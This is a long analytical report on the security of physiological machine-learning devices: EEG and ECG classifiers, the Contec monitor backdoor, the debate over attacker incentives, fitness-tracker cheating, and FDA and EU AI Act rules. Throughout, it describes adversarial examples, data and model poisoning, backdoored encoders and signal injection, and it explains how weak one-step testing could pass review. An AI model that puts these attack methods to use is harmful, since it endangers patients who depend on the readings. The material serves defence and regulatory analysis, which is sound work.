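Losing a quarter of the channels did about as much damage as PGD at ε = 0.25. With only a tenth of the channels missing, the decoder changed 42% of its answers, so accuracy understates the disruption. Shifting the signal by 32 samples, about an eighth of a second, had little effect.

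The severities can't be compared directly with ε. If PGD's budget limited the total length of the change and the noise severity was in standard deviations, the noise at 0.25 was about 150 times as long as the attack at 0.25. It still did less harm, because random changes mostly cancel out.

Mohammadi and Zarei found a similar contrast when they tested four seizure detectors under 36 conditions. Detection became clearly worse in 57 of 240 tests with ordinary faults and in 32 of 48 with attacks, even though the attacks took only one step. Attacks that changed the signal by 5% of a channel's standard deviation cut one detector's F1 score from 0.62 to about 0.06. Attacks meant to suppress detections also delayed the remaining ones, and the same detector's typical delay after the start of a seizure rose from 9 seconds to as much as 71. But the attacks altered the signal inside the detector, after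 its own processing, whereas the faults affected the raw recording, as real ones do.

The worst ordinary fault was slow noise from a poor electrode contact. At 200 microvolts, this noise cut the share of seizures one detector found from 57% to 6%, and cut its false alarms to 4% of their usual rate. To nurses on a ward, this would look like a night with few seizures. The detector fails because it divides each channel by its standard deviation before filtering out slow noise. If the noise is three times as strong as the brain signal, the division shrinks the signal to 1/√(1 + 3²), or 32% of its proper size. The filter then removes the noise, but the signal stays shrunken. Mohammadi and Zarei recommend filtering first.

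Other faults also have simple remedies. Širca, Alimardani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested large pre-trained EEG models on people whose recordings were not in the training data. BrainOmni was the most robust to noise, but its performance fell the most when each channel had a 50% chance of being replaced with zeros, by 12.8 points on average. When the researchers removed the dead channels from the input instead, it fell by only 2.4 points. In heart monitoring, *Robustness of convolutional neural networks to physiological electrocardiogram noise* found that movement and shifting electrodes also lowered F1 scores, by about 0.1 or 0.2 depending on how the researchers had turned the ECG into an image.

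The case for putting such faults first is strong, because electrodes dry out every day without any attack, and most adverse-event reports about machine-learning devices involve missing or faulty data. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) adds that reviewers expect new defences to be almost perfect but are much less strict about whether an attack would work in practice.

However, an attacker, unlike a loose electrode, can choose when to interfere and what answer the decoder gives, so how often each occurs isn't all that matters. Training on noise also gives little protection against changes computed to fool a model, as Goodfellow and colleagues found with handwritten digits.

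For most devices it still makes sense to fix the ordinary faults first, partly because an attacker can use them too. Someone who can loosen an electrode, or inject slow interference into its wire, could stop a seizure detector from raising an alarm without knowing anything about the model. Filtering before rescaling would also make that attack harder. It would do nothing against an attacker who can edit the processed signal, so a manufacturer that expects such an attacker also needs adversarial training and adaptive tests.

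## A patient monitor with a hidden connection, and how likely attacks on models are

Most of the attacks described so far took place in laboratories, and many, like those on ECG files, assumed that the attacker could edit a recording between the sensor and the model. At least one monitor in ordinary use allowed that kind of access. On 30 January 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned hospitals about the Contec CMS8000, a bedside monitor that displays a patient's ECG, heart rate, blood oxygen, blood pressure, temperature and breathing rate. Hospitals, clinics and home patients in the United States and Europe use it, sometimes under a reseller's brand name.

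Both agencies said that the monitor contained a backdoor, meaning a hidden way into the device. The word can also mean a rule that a model learns from poisoned data, but this case involves no poisoned model.

### What the agencies found

An outside researcher told CISA about a flaw in the monitor and some odd network traffic. According to CISA's *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* (2025), the agency then examined three versions of the monitor's built-in software and found the same function in all of them. The function switches on the network connection, contacts a fixed internet address and replaces the monitor's files with files from there. It doesn't check who made the new files and keeps no record of what it has replaced. The address belonged to a university, not to Contec or a hospital. Whoever controlled the address could have taken over the monitor.

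The monitor also sent patient data to that address. CISA set up a simulated network with an invented patient and attached a blood-pressure cuff, an oxygen sensor and ECG leads. The monitor began transmitting the patient's details and readings as soon as it started up. CISA saw the monitor try to connect to the university's real address but never saw data reach it.

An attacker could have used these flaws to crash a monitor or corrupt its data, according to the FDA's *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* (2025). In a separate advisory, CISA gave them a severity score of 9.3 and warned that someone could exploit every vulnerable monitor on a shared network at once. The FDA still reported no known incidents, injuries or deaths when it updated its notice in July 2025. But a hospital would have struggled to tell tampering from an ordinary malfunction,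 because the monitor didn't log which files had changed.

In December 2024, Contec sent CISA a fix that removed the command for switching on the network connection at startup. The hidden function still worked because it had its own command to switch on the connection. By July 2025, Contec had a patch ready that removes networking altogether. Staff then have to be in the room to see the readings, so a hospital that relied on a central monitoring station needs a different device.

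### Planted or careless

Researchers at the security company Claroty bought one of the monitors and read the software from its memory chip. Claroty's *Do the CONTEC CMS8000 Patient Monitors Contain a Chinese Backdoor?* argues instead that Contec designed the device badly but was not hiding anything.

The main evidence is that the address appears in the manual. Contec and its resellers tell hospitals to assign it to their own central monitoring computer. If a hospital does so and keeps that traffic on its own network, the monitor connects to that computer and the data stays in the building. But Contec chose a public internet address instead of one reserved for private networks, so the monitor's requests can go out to the internet if a hospital hasn't set up its network as the manual describes. Claroty found no file server at the public address, and its researchers could trigger the update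 only by pressing a button while the monitor was starting. Tenable's *CVE-2025-0626* also describes an update that has to be started by hand, in this case from the user menu.

CISA had thought it very unlikely that the function was meant to deliver updates, since proper updates have version numbers and a check on their origin. Claroty's explanation seems better, because someone planting a secret channel would be unlikely to print its address in the manual, and careless engineers also leave out version numbers and checks. The button is less reassuring than it sounds, though, because in CISA's test the monitor began sending patient data without anyone asking for an update.

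The danger to patients hardly depends on what Contec intended. At a conference in 2022, Claroty had already shown that its researchers could impersonate the server at that address and install their own software on the monitor. They could then fake a patient's vital signs or lock the device for ransom. An attacker with that much control does not need to change an ECG by 10 microvolts. Any model reading the monitor's output would receive whatever heartbeat the attacker had faked, and adversarial training would help no more than it does against signal injection.

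### Protections outside the model

Signed updates would have blocked Claroty's attack. The manufacturer computes a short fingerprint of the update file and signs it with a private key that stays inside the company. The monitor holds the matching public key, computes the fingerprint again and installs the file only if the signature matches. Someone impersonating the update server can't produce a valid signature without the private key. Signatures would have been no protection if Contec had planted the function on purpose, because it could have signed the update itself.

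The monitor also identified its server only by an address, which another computer on the network can claim. Encryption alone wouldn't have fixed this, because the monitor could still send encrypted readings to the wrong computer. The monitor has to check the server's certificate, a signed proof of identity, before it sends anything. The server should also check the monitor's identity, or an attacker could send it fake readings that appear to come from the monitor.

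Network separation works whatever the manufacturer intended, and a hospital can set it up without waiting for a patch. Claroty recommends blocking all traffic from the hospital to the monitor's range of addresses, and routing any necessary traffic only to the hospital's own central computer. This keeps patient data in the building and stops outsiders from supplying files. It is less effective against an attacker who already controls a computer on the same part of the network.

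Manufacturers also need a way for outsiders to report flaws, and the law partly requires one. A report from an outsider led to the discovery of the hidden function, and CISA's own tests showed that the December patch had failed. But more than two years passed between Claroty's demonstration and the public warnings. Until a fix is available, staff can follow the FDA's advice to unplug the network cable, turn off any wireless connection and check whether the displayed readings match the patient's condition.

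### Why medicine might attract attackers

The Contec monitor offered a simple way to falsify readings. Researchers disagree about whether anyone would bother to fool a model instead. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, argued that health care is a likely place for such attacks to begin because so much money depends on the data.

American insurers process billions of claims a year, and hospitals and doctors want higher payments than insurers want to make. Finlayson and colleagues put the value of medical fraud at $250 billion. Many providers already adjust what they submit. The Endocrine Society's website, for example, advised doctors not to enter the billing code for metabolic syndrome for patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to refuse that combination. It suggested entering codes for the component diseases, such as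 high blood pressure, instead. These codes are all true, but the doctor chooses them to get a particular result from the insurer's system, much as an attacker chooses changes to an ECG.

Finlayson and colleagues expect cheating to become more sophisticated as insurers add checks. For example, an insurer might pay for removing a mole only if a classifier calls it malignant. A dishonest clinic might first send a picture of another patient's mole. If the insurer starts checking whose mole is pictured, the clinic needs a picture of the right mole that the classifier wrongly calls malignant. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018) showed that medical image classifiers can be fooled in this way. PGD cut the accuracy of three classifiers from between 88% and 95% to zero. Transfer attacks, computed on separately trained models of the same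 design, cut it to 0.01%, 15.1% and 37.9%.

The same sequence could happen with ECGs. Someone could at first submit another patient's recording, but heartbeats can identify people, so an insurer could detect the swap. A small change to the patient's own recording, like the smooth attack by Han and colleagues, would pass that check. Finlayson and colleagues also suggest that a company testing a drug could slightly alter patients' wearable recordings after treatment so that an algorithm reports an improvement.

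They are worried about fraud rather than murder. In Axios' *A blind spot for medical AI* (2019), Finlayson said, "There's way more effective ways to kill a person". Some motives might even be good. For example, a doctor who is certain that a patient needs a strong painkiller might word the record so that an insurer's risk model approves the drug.

Building on this last point, Slee (2019) argues in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning* that many altered inputs are workarounds that doctors use to correct a system's mistakes, and that in a single case nobody may be able to tell a workaround from an attack. Finlayson and colleagues propose storing a fingerprint of each recording when it is captured, so that investigators can detect later changes. Slee objects that this would also stop workarounds and would favour the insurer. His objection is strong for billing codes and written notes, which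 involve judgement, but weaker for an ECG, because a doctor who disagrees with the classifier should be able to overrule it openly without editing the recording.

### Why attackers might not bother

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that a motivated attacker will choose whichever working method takes the least money and effort, and that this is rarely a calculated change to a model's input. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no real incident caused by adversarial examples.

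They also examined about 9,000 phishing pages (websites that imitate real ones to steal passwords) that had left a security company's detector uncertain in July 2022. Most were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers looked closely at a few of the others and found tricks that had been known for decades.

A deployed model is usually one part of a larger system. Facebook's spam detection has several layers, each of which combines machine learning with other techniques, and an attacker has to get past all of them. The verdict also comes after a delay, which makes it harder for the attacker to learn which change worked. Apple's blood-pressure feature has some of the same advantages, because it averages readings over 30 days and asks the wearer to confirm the result with a cuff.

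Attacks also take time, though researchers usually count only queries to the model. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a hidden detector, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues found that only three of 88 papers on attacks and defences at four leading security conferences gave a cost in money.

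Other work supports this view. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposed real-world attacks and noted that academics had carried out some of them without malice, so it is unclear who would do the same for gain. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same argument about network intrusion detectors, whose gradients outsiders can't obtain. The point about gradients applies less well to wearables, because a public encoder gives anyone gradients that may transfer to private models, and the owner of a wristband can study the device for as long as they like.

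Models could be at risk even if no real attacker ever computes a gradient, because attackers can also alter inputs without one. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that they could try random changes and keep whichever works best. The boundary attack on speech models needed only the model's answers.

### Cheating for fitness rewards

Fitness rewards are a good test of both arguments, because people have a reason to deceive the sensor and complete control over it. *Enjoying rewards you didn't earn?*, a page from the South African insurer Discovery, describes members who lie in bed waving an arm until they reach 10,000 steps, or who strap the tracker to a dog's collar. TechCentral reported that Discovery tightened its rules to reduce such abuse. Feibus (2016) wrote that UnitedHealthcare's reward programme in the United States depended on algorithms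 to catch people who attached trackers to dogs or paint-mixing machines.

For less than $5, people can now buy devices that move a phone to earn rewards from apps that pay people to walk. These devices, which Lee (2025) studied in *Real Steps or Not*, can produce up to 10,000 steps an hour, more than three times the rate that Trippel and colleagues achieved by playing sound at a fitness tracker.

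The companies have responded with checks. The app Sweatcoin compares the number of steps with the distance measured by GPS, according to *Physical Activity Behavior Change Driven by Engagement With an Incentive-Based App*. This catches a machine on a desk, but it also denies rewards for real steps on an indoor treadmill. Forkast reported that some users of STEPN, a similar app, lost access during an anti-cheating update because the system wrongly flagged them as bots.

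In an early study, 14 people tried to fool a phone's activity tracker, for instance by shaking the phone while sitting down. According to Shirley Ryan AbilityLab's *No more cheating your FitBit*, a model trained only on normal activity identified the true activity 38% of the time, and one also trained on the cheating did so 84% of the time. As participants changed their methods, the researchers retested and retrained the model up to six times. This is a kind of adversarial training in which people, rather than PGD, search for inputs that fool the model. Even so, one of the researchers told Northwestern University (2016) that the system couldn't recognise a tracker attached to a dog.

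Lee's detector separates human walking from the movements of step machines, and achieved an F1 score of 0.994 on machines that weren't in its training data. It doesn't cover users who alter the app or its data, and they might be the next problem if such detectors became common. Even then, replaying a recording of a real walk would probably be easier than computing an adversarial example.

These cases support Apruzzese and colleagues on the methods cheats choose. They also support Finlayson and colleagues on motive, since people cheated for rewards as small as a free coffee, and companies did add checks in response. None of the cheating involved gradients or a model that reads emotions.

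### What the lack of known attacks can show

Finlayson and colleagues wrote in 2019 that nobody had yet found cutting-edge adversarial attacks in health care. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the incident database in 2022, so neither source covers the years since. They also concede, when discussing whether real attackers compute gradients, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

The absence of known attacks is stronger evidence that attacks are rare if investigators are likely to recognise them. Suppose 50 attacks had taken place and investigators had a 10% chance of recognising each one. They would miss all 50 only about once in 200 times, so finding none would be good evidence that there hadn't been 50. If the chance were 1%, they would miss all 50 about 60% of the time, and finding none would be very weak evidence.

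For small changes to health recordings, the lower figure may be closer to the truth. Attackers design these changes to escape notice and can choose borderline cases, on which specialists already disagree. Investigators may also mistake the result for an ordinary data fault. The lack of known cases is therefore decent evidence that frequent, crude attacks are not happening, but a few careful ones could have gone unnoticed.

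Past cases also reflect how much effort attacks took at the time. AI that finds software flaws easily would make the simpler routes even easier. Claroty's researchers had to remove a memory chip from the monitor and then work out what its software did. AI could do much of that software analysis and let attackers examine many more products. Manufacturers could run the same search before release, but devices already in hospitals are slow to change. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues note that in 2013 most American hospitals still used diagnostic codes published in 1978, although their replacement had come out in 1990. Attackers would probably gain more than defenders while existing devices remain in use.

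Over a longer period, the effect could reverse. If manufacturers used AI to remove most of the easy flaws, attacks on the model would become more attractive by comparison. AI could also write the code for those attacks, which would reduce the expert time that Apruzzese and colleagues count as a large part of the cost. A manufacturer whose monitor accepts unsigned files should fix that before paying for adversarial training. An insurer that pays claims based on a model's reading of an ECG, and already checks whose ECG it is, has more reason to test the model itself.

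## What American and European rules require

American law requires makers of many medical devices to keep their products secure, but its binding text doesn't mention AI models. The European Union's AI Act explicitly mentions poisoning and adversarial examples, but the duties to guard against them don't start until December 2027 at the earliest. In both places, which rules apply depends heavily on what the manufacturer says the product is for, so two watches with the same sensor and model can fall under very different rules.

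### Binding duties in the United States

Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act took effect in March 2023. It covers any "cyber device", which the U.S. Code's *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* defines as a device that includes software, can connect to the internet and has features that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats. A company that applies to the FDA to sell one must submit a list of its software components, including open-source ones, and a plan for finding and fixing security flaws after release. The plan must include a way to handle reports from outsiders. The company must also maintain processes that give "reasonable assurance" that the device and related systems are secure, and offer patches on a regular cycle for known unacceptable flaws and as soon as possible for critical ones.

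The FDA can refuse to authorise a device because of its security alone, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *From Vulnerability to Violation* (2025), and a manufacturer that fails to maintain its security processes commits a prohibited act. But these duties arise when a company applies to the FDA, so they don't cover a monitor that hospitals bought before 2023 unless its manufacturer changes it in a way that requires a new application. The law also requires manufacturers to offer patches, but it doesn't require hospitals to install them.

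The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), issued in February, contains more than fifty pages of guidance on how to comply. Most of it is not binding. The word "should" marks a recommendation, and a manufacturer can satisfy the law in another way. The guidance recommends that manufacturers map out possible attacks, test the device's defences, encrypt data and log suspicious events. DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026) points out that it mandates no specific technical measure.

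The FDA considers a device able to connect to the internet if it has Bluetooth or a USB port, even one that only a technician uses, so nearly every wearable medical device is covered. The agency is more flexible about patches. The maker of a connected thermometer may be able to justify longer gaps between patches than the maker of a surgical robot, although the FDA warns that a hacked thermometer could give an attacker a way into other equipment.

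One part of the guidance fits machine learning badly. The FDA lists "a change to an algorithm" among the changes unlikely to affect security, provided the software's structure and connections stay the same. A company applying to make such a change can submit less security documentation. Retraining a classifier on new recordings would seem to qualify, since only the model's parameters change, but an attacker can plant a backdoor through those recordings. The FDA says only that the listed changes "could" be unlikely to affect security, so a reviewer could still ask about the new data.

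### What the FDA has drafted about AI

The FDA deals with attacks on models in a separate document, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), which is still a draft marked "Not for implementation". In October, Taylor reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) that finishing it was among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year ending in September 2027.

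The draft names seven risks that an attacker could cause or make worse:

- data poisoning
- model inversion and stealing, which reveal details of a model or copy it
- model evasion, the draft's term for what adversarial examples do
- data leakage, which exposes private training data or patients' inputs
- overfitting, which leaves a model unable to cope with modified patient data
- model bias, which an attacker can create or worsen, for example with a backdoor
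- performance drift, in which gradual changes to the input make a model less accurate

In its draft, the FDA asks for less testing than this list would call for, with a minimum of fuzz testing and penetration testing. Fuzz testing feeds the software malformed input, such as a truncated file, to see whether it fails. In penetration testing, specialists try to break into the device. An ECG that an attacker has changed by 10 microvolts is still well formed, so fuzz testing is unlikely to expose the weakness, and penetration testers may never look for it unless somebody asks them to attack the model. The FDA doesn't ask for adaptive attacks, but it does ask manufacturers to explain why their tests suit the model's risks, which gives a reviewer grounds to demand more.

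To counter evasion, the draft suggests adversarial training and strict checks on incoming data. It also includes a request that manufacturers report any loss of accuracy, which is sensible given the losses seen with some ECG classifiers. The suggestions against poisoning are weaker. They include digital fingerprints of data files, which don't protect against a dishonest publisher, and adversarial training, which is an odd remedy for false labels because it relies on correct ones.

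Other parts of the draft address the problems with public datasets and encoders more directly. The draft asks a manufacturer that builds on a pre-trained model to state how it obtained the model and which data went into it. It also says that test recordings should generally come from different sites than the training recordings. Following this advice would at least keep a developer from testing a poisoned model on recordings from the same poisoned collection.

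A second document, AAMI CR515:2025 from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation, already has some official standing. It describes security threats to medical devices that use machine learning. According to ANSI's *AAMI CR515:2025*, it covers only threats that are unique to machine learning or affect it differently, and it supplements AAMI SW96, a broader standard for device security. The law firm Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* counts 15 types of threat in it, including poisoning, evasion, compromised third-party components and tampering with a model's output after it is produced.

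The FDA added AAMI CR515 to its list of recognised standards on 19 February 2026 (Arnett, *FDA Recognizes AAMI CR515*). Recognition lets manufacturers cite the document in an application but doesn't oblige them to follow it. CR515 is a consensus report, a shorter format than a full standard, which AAMI's committee chose because the subject was urgent (AAMI, 2026).

FDA reviewers may already expect more than the formal status of these documents implies. The law firm Hogan Lovells describes a "dramatic increase" in FDA questions about the security of AI devices, including data poisoning. Some of the questions concern products whose only connection is a USB port. The firm gives no figures and sees only its own clients' cases, but a manufacturer that ignored the draft because it isn't final would be taking a risk.

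### Stress trackers that escape review

None of this applies to most products that claim only to help people manage stress. Software meant to encourage a healthy lifestyle, with no connection to disease, is not a medical device under American law. Other low-risk wellness products may count as devices, but the FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements against them. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* describes this distinction and notes that the agency's current policy does not specifically address products that use AI.

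The FDA's policy *General Wellness* (2026), dated 6 January, lists relaxation, stress management, sleep, fitness and mental acuity among the acceptable purposes for a product. A product can also mention certain illnesses if it only promotes healthy habits. For example, an app that tracks sleep, work and exercise may claim that this "may help living well with anxiety", but an app that claims to help treat an anxiety disorder falls outside the policy. A headset that reports how calm its wearer is during meditation would probably qualify if its maker made no medical claims.

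A wearable that estimates something about the body, such as heart-rate variability, must meet further conditions to qualify for the exemption. It can't pierce the skin, replace an authorised medical device or guide treatment. If it displays values like those doctors use, the manufacturer must have validated them. It may suggest seeing a professional, but it can't name a disease, call the reading abnormal or apply a clinical threshold. Apple's blood-pressure warning names hypertension, so it could not qualify.

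The FDA's example is a wristband that reports sleep, pulse and blood pressure to help its wearer judge activity and recovery. In July 2025 the agency sent a warning letter to the wearables company WHOOP about a feature called Blood Pressure Insights, but six months later it stepped back from the position it took in that letter, according to Blank Rome's *FDA Loosens the Reins on Wearable Tech*. The exemption for hardware rests on the agency's discretion, so the agency could narrow it again without a new law.

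The FDA considers a product low-risk if it isn't invasive or implanted and doesn't use a technology, such as a laser, that could hurt someone without special controls. None of these criteria covers tampering. The agency acknowledges that exercise trackers can be inaccurate but accepts this when the maker makes no claims about disease. It also says that a product isn't shown to be safe or effective just because its policy on low-risk products covers it.

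A company that never applies to the FDA has no duties under section 524B. Other laws may apply, and DLA Piper mentions the Federal Trade Commission Act, a federal rule on breaches of health data, and state privacy laws. These mainly protect people's information and stop companies from misleading customers, so they give little help to someone whose watch wrongly shows that they are calm because an attacker has altered the signal.

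### Article 15 and its list of attacks

The AI Act takes a more direct approach. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level throughout their life. They must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, the provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to five kinds of problem:

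- data poisoning
- model poisoning, which manipulates pre-trained components used in training
- adversarial examples, defined as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake"
- confidentiality attacks, which try to extract private information from the system
- flaws in the model

The second item matters most for products built on a downloaded encoder. The speech encoder that passed its backdoor to a model trained on clean data is the kind of component the Act describes, and a provider that uses one is still responsible for it even if somebody else trained it.

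The phrase "where appropriate" is open-ended, and the Act doesn't set a perturbation budget, a minimum accuracy under attack or a test method. That may be wise in a law that covers products from heart monitors to exam software, but what it requires in practice will depend on technical standards and how strictly regulators read them.

### Emotion recognition under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system for identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Biometric data includes personal data from technical processing of physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, so the definition can cover systems that read a pulse or brain waves as well as those that read a face or voice. The Act's preamble counts happiness, anger and shame among its examples of emotions but excludes physical states such as pain and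 fatigue, so the definition doesn't cover a system that warns a tired pilot.

Annex III of the EU AI Act classes emotion recognition as high-risk wherever the law permits it. Some other systems on that list can avoid this classification if they do only minor tasks, but the exception doesn't cover systems that profile people, and inferring someone's emotions almost always involves profiling.

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned the sale and use of AI systems for inferring emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The largest fines are €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Guidelines that the European Commission published that month interpret the exceptions narrowly. The Commission expects systems used for therapy to be approved medical devices, and it rejects general monitoring of employees' stress as a health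 or safety measure. The guidelines aren't binding, but an employer who ignored them would need a good justification.

Organisations that use a permitted emotion-reading system must tell the people exposed to it. The law firm VdA confirms that this duty has applied since 2 August 2026 and that the recent amendment did not postpone it. No one will have a duty to protect these systems from attack until more than a year after that date.

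### Later dates and missing standards

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the EU AI Act, passed in the European Parliament in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57 and is now in force. It delayed the Act's high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, which include emotion recognition. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028.

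According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a stand-alone system that reaches the market before 2 December 2027 has to meet the requirements only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. An emotion recognition system launched in November 2027 and left largely unchanged might therefore never have to meet Article 15. If regulators would treat retraining as a substantial modification, the maker also has a reason not to retrain a weak model.

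Medical devices stay within the Act's high-risk rules, unlike machinery, which the amendment moved to a part of the Act with far fewer direct obligations. According to Orrick, the Commission can limit the Act's requirements where a product's own safety law already contains equivalent rules on AI. The Commission has until 2 August 2028 to clarify how this works, which is also the day the duties begin. Manufacturers will also get guidance on how the two sets of rules fit together, but in the meantime they have to prepare for both.

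The amendment also narrows the definition of "safety component", which helps determine when AI inside a regulated product is high-risk. A feature that only makes a product more convenient no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger someone. This could exempt a program that manages a heart monitor's battery-saving mode, if a failure couldn't interrupt the monitoring, but it wouldn't exempt the program that reads the heartbeat.

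The delay is largely due to missing standards. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the new dates and explains that they allow time for the necessary standards and support to be ready. Once the EU has adopted a standard for Article 15, regulators will presume that a company following it complies with the requirements it covers. Without such standards, the Act generally requires an outside body to assess emotion recognition systems. The amendment obliges the Commission to ask for standards that cover the AI Act and existing product laws together. This should save medical-device makers from following two sets of instructions, but it gives the people writing the standards more work.

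### One watch under three sets of claims

Suppose a company makes a watch that measures the pulse with light and uses a model to estimate stress. The table shows how the company's main duties depend on how it sells the watch.

| Sold for | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Managing stress | No FDA review if the claims and readings fit the wellness policy | Article 15 from 2 December 2027 if the watch infers emotions |
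| Diagnosing an anxiety disorder | FDA authorisation and section 524B | Medical-device law now; Article 15 from 2 August 2028 |
| Monitoring employees | FDA duties depend on the claims, not on the buyer | Banned if it infers emotions, except for medical or safety reasons |

The wellness version is the hardest to classify in Europe, because the AI Act doesn't specify whether stress is an emotion. A company could argue that its watch reports a physical state, like fatigue, especially if the screen shows only "high load on the body". That argument would be much weaker if the watch labels users anxious or upset. The Commission's remarks about stress at work suggest that it regards at least some stress monitoring as emotion recognition. If regulators agree, a product that needs no review in the United States would be high-risk in Europe. Either way, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act is due to impose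 general security duties on connected wearables from December 2027.

Someone who wears the watch for private reasons has no duty to inform anyone, because the AI Act's rules for users don't cover personal activities. A clinic or insurer that gave people the watch and read the results would have that duty if the watch inferred emotions.

To sell the watch for diagnosis in the United States, the company would have to submit evidence that it works, a plan for handling security flaws and a list of its software components. It could also expect questions about poisoned data. In Europe, an independent body would normally have to assess the watch under medical-device law, which already requires protection against unauthorised access. If the watch also inferred emotions, it might count as high-risk both for diagnosis and for emotion inference. It isn't clear which of the two dates would then apply,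 so a cautious company would prepare for the earlier one.

For the employer's version, the FDA would still look mainly at the company's claims. The Americans with Disabilities Act restricts medical examinations of employees, so it affects whether an employer may collect a reading, but it does not address faked readings. In Europe, an employer could not use the watch to track morale or general stress if it inferred emotions. Using it to keep a dangerously distressed crane operator off a machine might qualify for the safety exception. The employer would then have to inform the staff, and the watch would have to meet Article 15 from December 2027. A false reading could do the most harm in these permitted uses, and an employee who fears losing a shift has a strong motive to produce one.

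### Attacks that no rule clearly reaches

Article 15 may not cover that employee. It requires systems to resist "unauthorised third parties", and people wearing watches that their employer gave them are neither unauthorised nor obviously third parties. The same is true of an insurance customer who straps a tracker to a dog. The Act lists attacks without specifying who must carry them out, so a regulator could argue that it covers wearers too. But shaking a tracker isn't much like the adversarial examples that the Act's drafters seem to have had in mind.

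It is also unclear whether the rules cover signal injection. The Act describes adversarial examples as inputs that cause the model to make a mistake, but a model that labels a fake, regular heartbeat "regular rhythm" has classified its input correctly. The Act's general duty to resist interference with a system's outputs probably covers signal injection, if a regulator accepts that a badly shielded wire is a weakness of the AI system. The FDA's draft mentions forged and modified inputs but does not distinguish between an edited file and a false signal fed to a sensor. It suggests checking that data follow expected patterns, which would not stop an attacker who injects a normal-looking pulse.

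Neither set of rules requires much of the people who publish free datasets and encoders. The AI Act requires companies that supply components for a high-risk system to give the system's provider the information and help it needs, but exempts most suppliers of free, open-source components. The manufacturer is responsible for a poisoned encoder but may have no right to be told where the encoder's training data came from.

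An attack that only delays or reorders the feedback to a self-adjusting ECG monitor is even harder to fit under these rules, because it alters neither the signal nor the training data in the usual sense. The Act addresses feedback in systems that keep learning, but the provision is about biased outputs influencing later inputs. The FDA's description of performance drift is closer to this kind of attack, but it covers changes to the data, not to their order.

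Even where the rules name an attack, they do not specify how strong the defence must be. A manufacturer could test its model with a single FGSM step, report high accuracy and say that it had considered adversarial examples. That could pass review unless the reviewer noticed that the manufacturer had not tried a stronger attack.

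## A defence plan for a stress-monitoring wristband

This plan illustrates how the defences could fit together for a hypothetical company preparing to sell a wristband that estimates stress. Nobody has tested the plan as a whole. The wristband records PPG, movement and skin conductance, which rises when the wearer sweats. Every three minutes, a model turns these signals into a stress score from 0 to 100, which a phone app shows to the wearer. The app also has a coach, a chatbot that reads the scores and gives advice. About 2,100 people wear the wristband day and night, so it produces roughly a million readings a day.

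### What the score means when nobody interferes

Security can only preserve the value a stress score already has, which may be small. *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data* (Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues, 2025) reports on 781 students in the Netherlands who wore a Garmin watch for about three months and rated their stress on a seven-point scale up to four times a day. When a student reported one point more stress than usual, the watch's stress score, which is out of 100, rose by an average of 0.49 points. At that rate, the score would rise by only about three points between the lowest and highest stress ratings. Among students who felt equally stressed, the score was about 23 points higher in the evening than in the morning.

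The link also varied from person to person. The statistical model assumed that this variation followed a bell curve, and if it did, the score tended to fall as stress rose for about a third of the students. The watch did better on sleep, where its measurements were linked ten times as strongly to the students' reports.

One likely reason is that the watch detects arousal (how activated the body is) but not whether the wearer finds the experience pleasant. Excitement speeds up the heart much as fear does. *Examining the Use of Consumer Wearable Devices and Digital Tools* (2026) describes a study by Van der Mee and colleagues in which Garmin's score rose with intense positive moods but not with intense negative ones. In another study in the same review, heart rate alone tracked reported stress better than Garmin's stress score.

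The students' answers were also an imperfect measure of stress. Each came from a single question, and most students reported little stress, so there was little variation for the watch's score to match. Siepe and colleagues therefore don't conclude that the score is wrong. It may measure something real that differs from what people mean by stress.

Researchers also disagree about whether each emotion has its own bodily pattern. Barrett's *Variation is the norm* reports that four meta-analyses covering hundreds of experiments found no consistent pattern for any emotion in the autonomic nervous system, which controls heart rate and sweating. In her view, the same emotion involves different bodily responses on different occasions, even in one person, though these responses aren't random. *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* (Siegel, Sands and colleagues, 2018), a large meta-analysis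 that Barrett co-wrote, also questions whether each emotion has a "fingerprint".

*Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions* (2022) sets out the opposing view that each emotion should produce its own pattern, because it lasts seconds and prepares the body for a particular action. Even if that is right, a score covering three minutes could blur the pattern. The wristband would also have to recognise the pattern from very few signals, and *The rise of super-emotional intelligence* (2026) notes that skin conductance responds to effort, novelty and temperature as well as to emotion.

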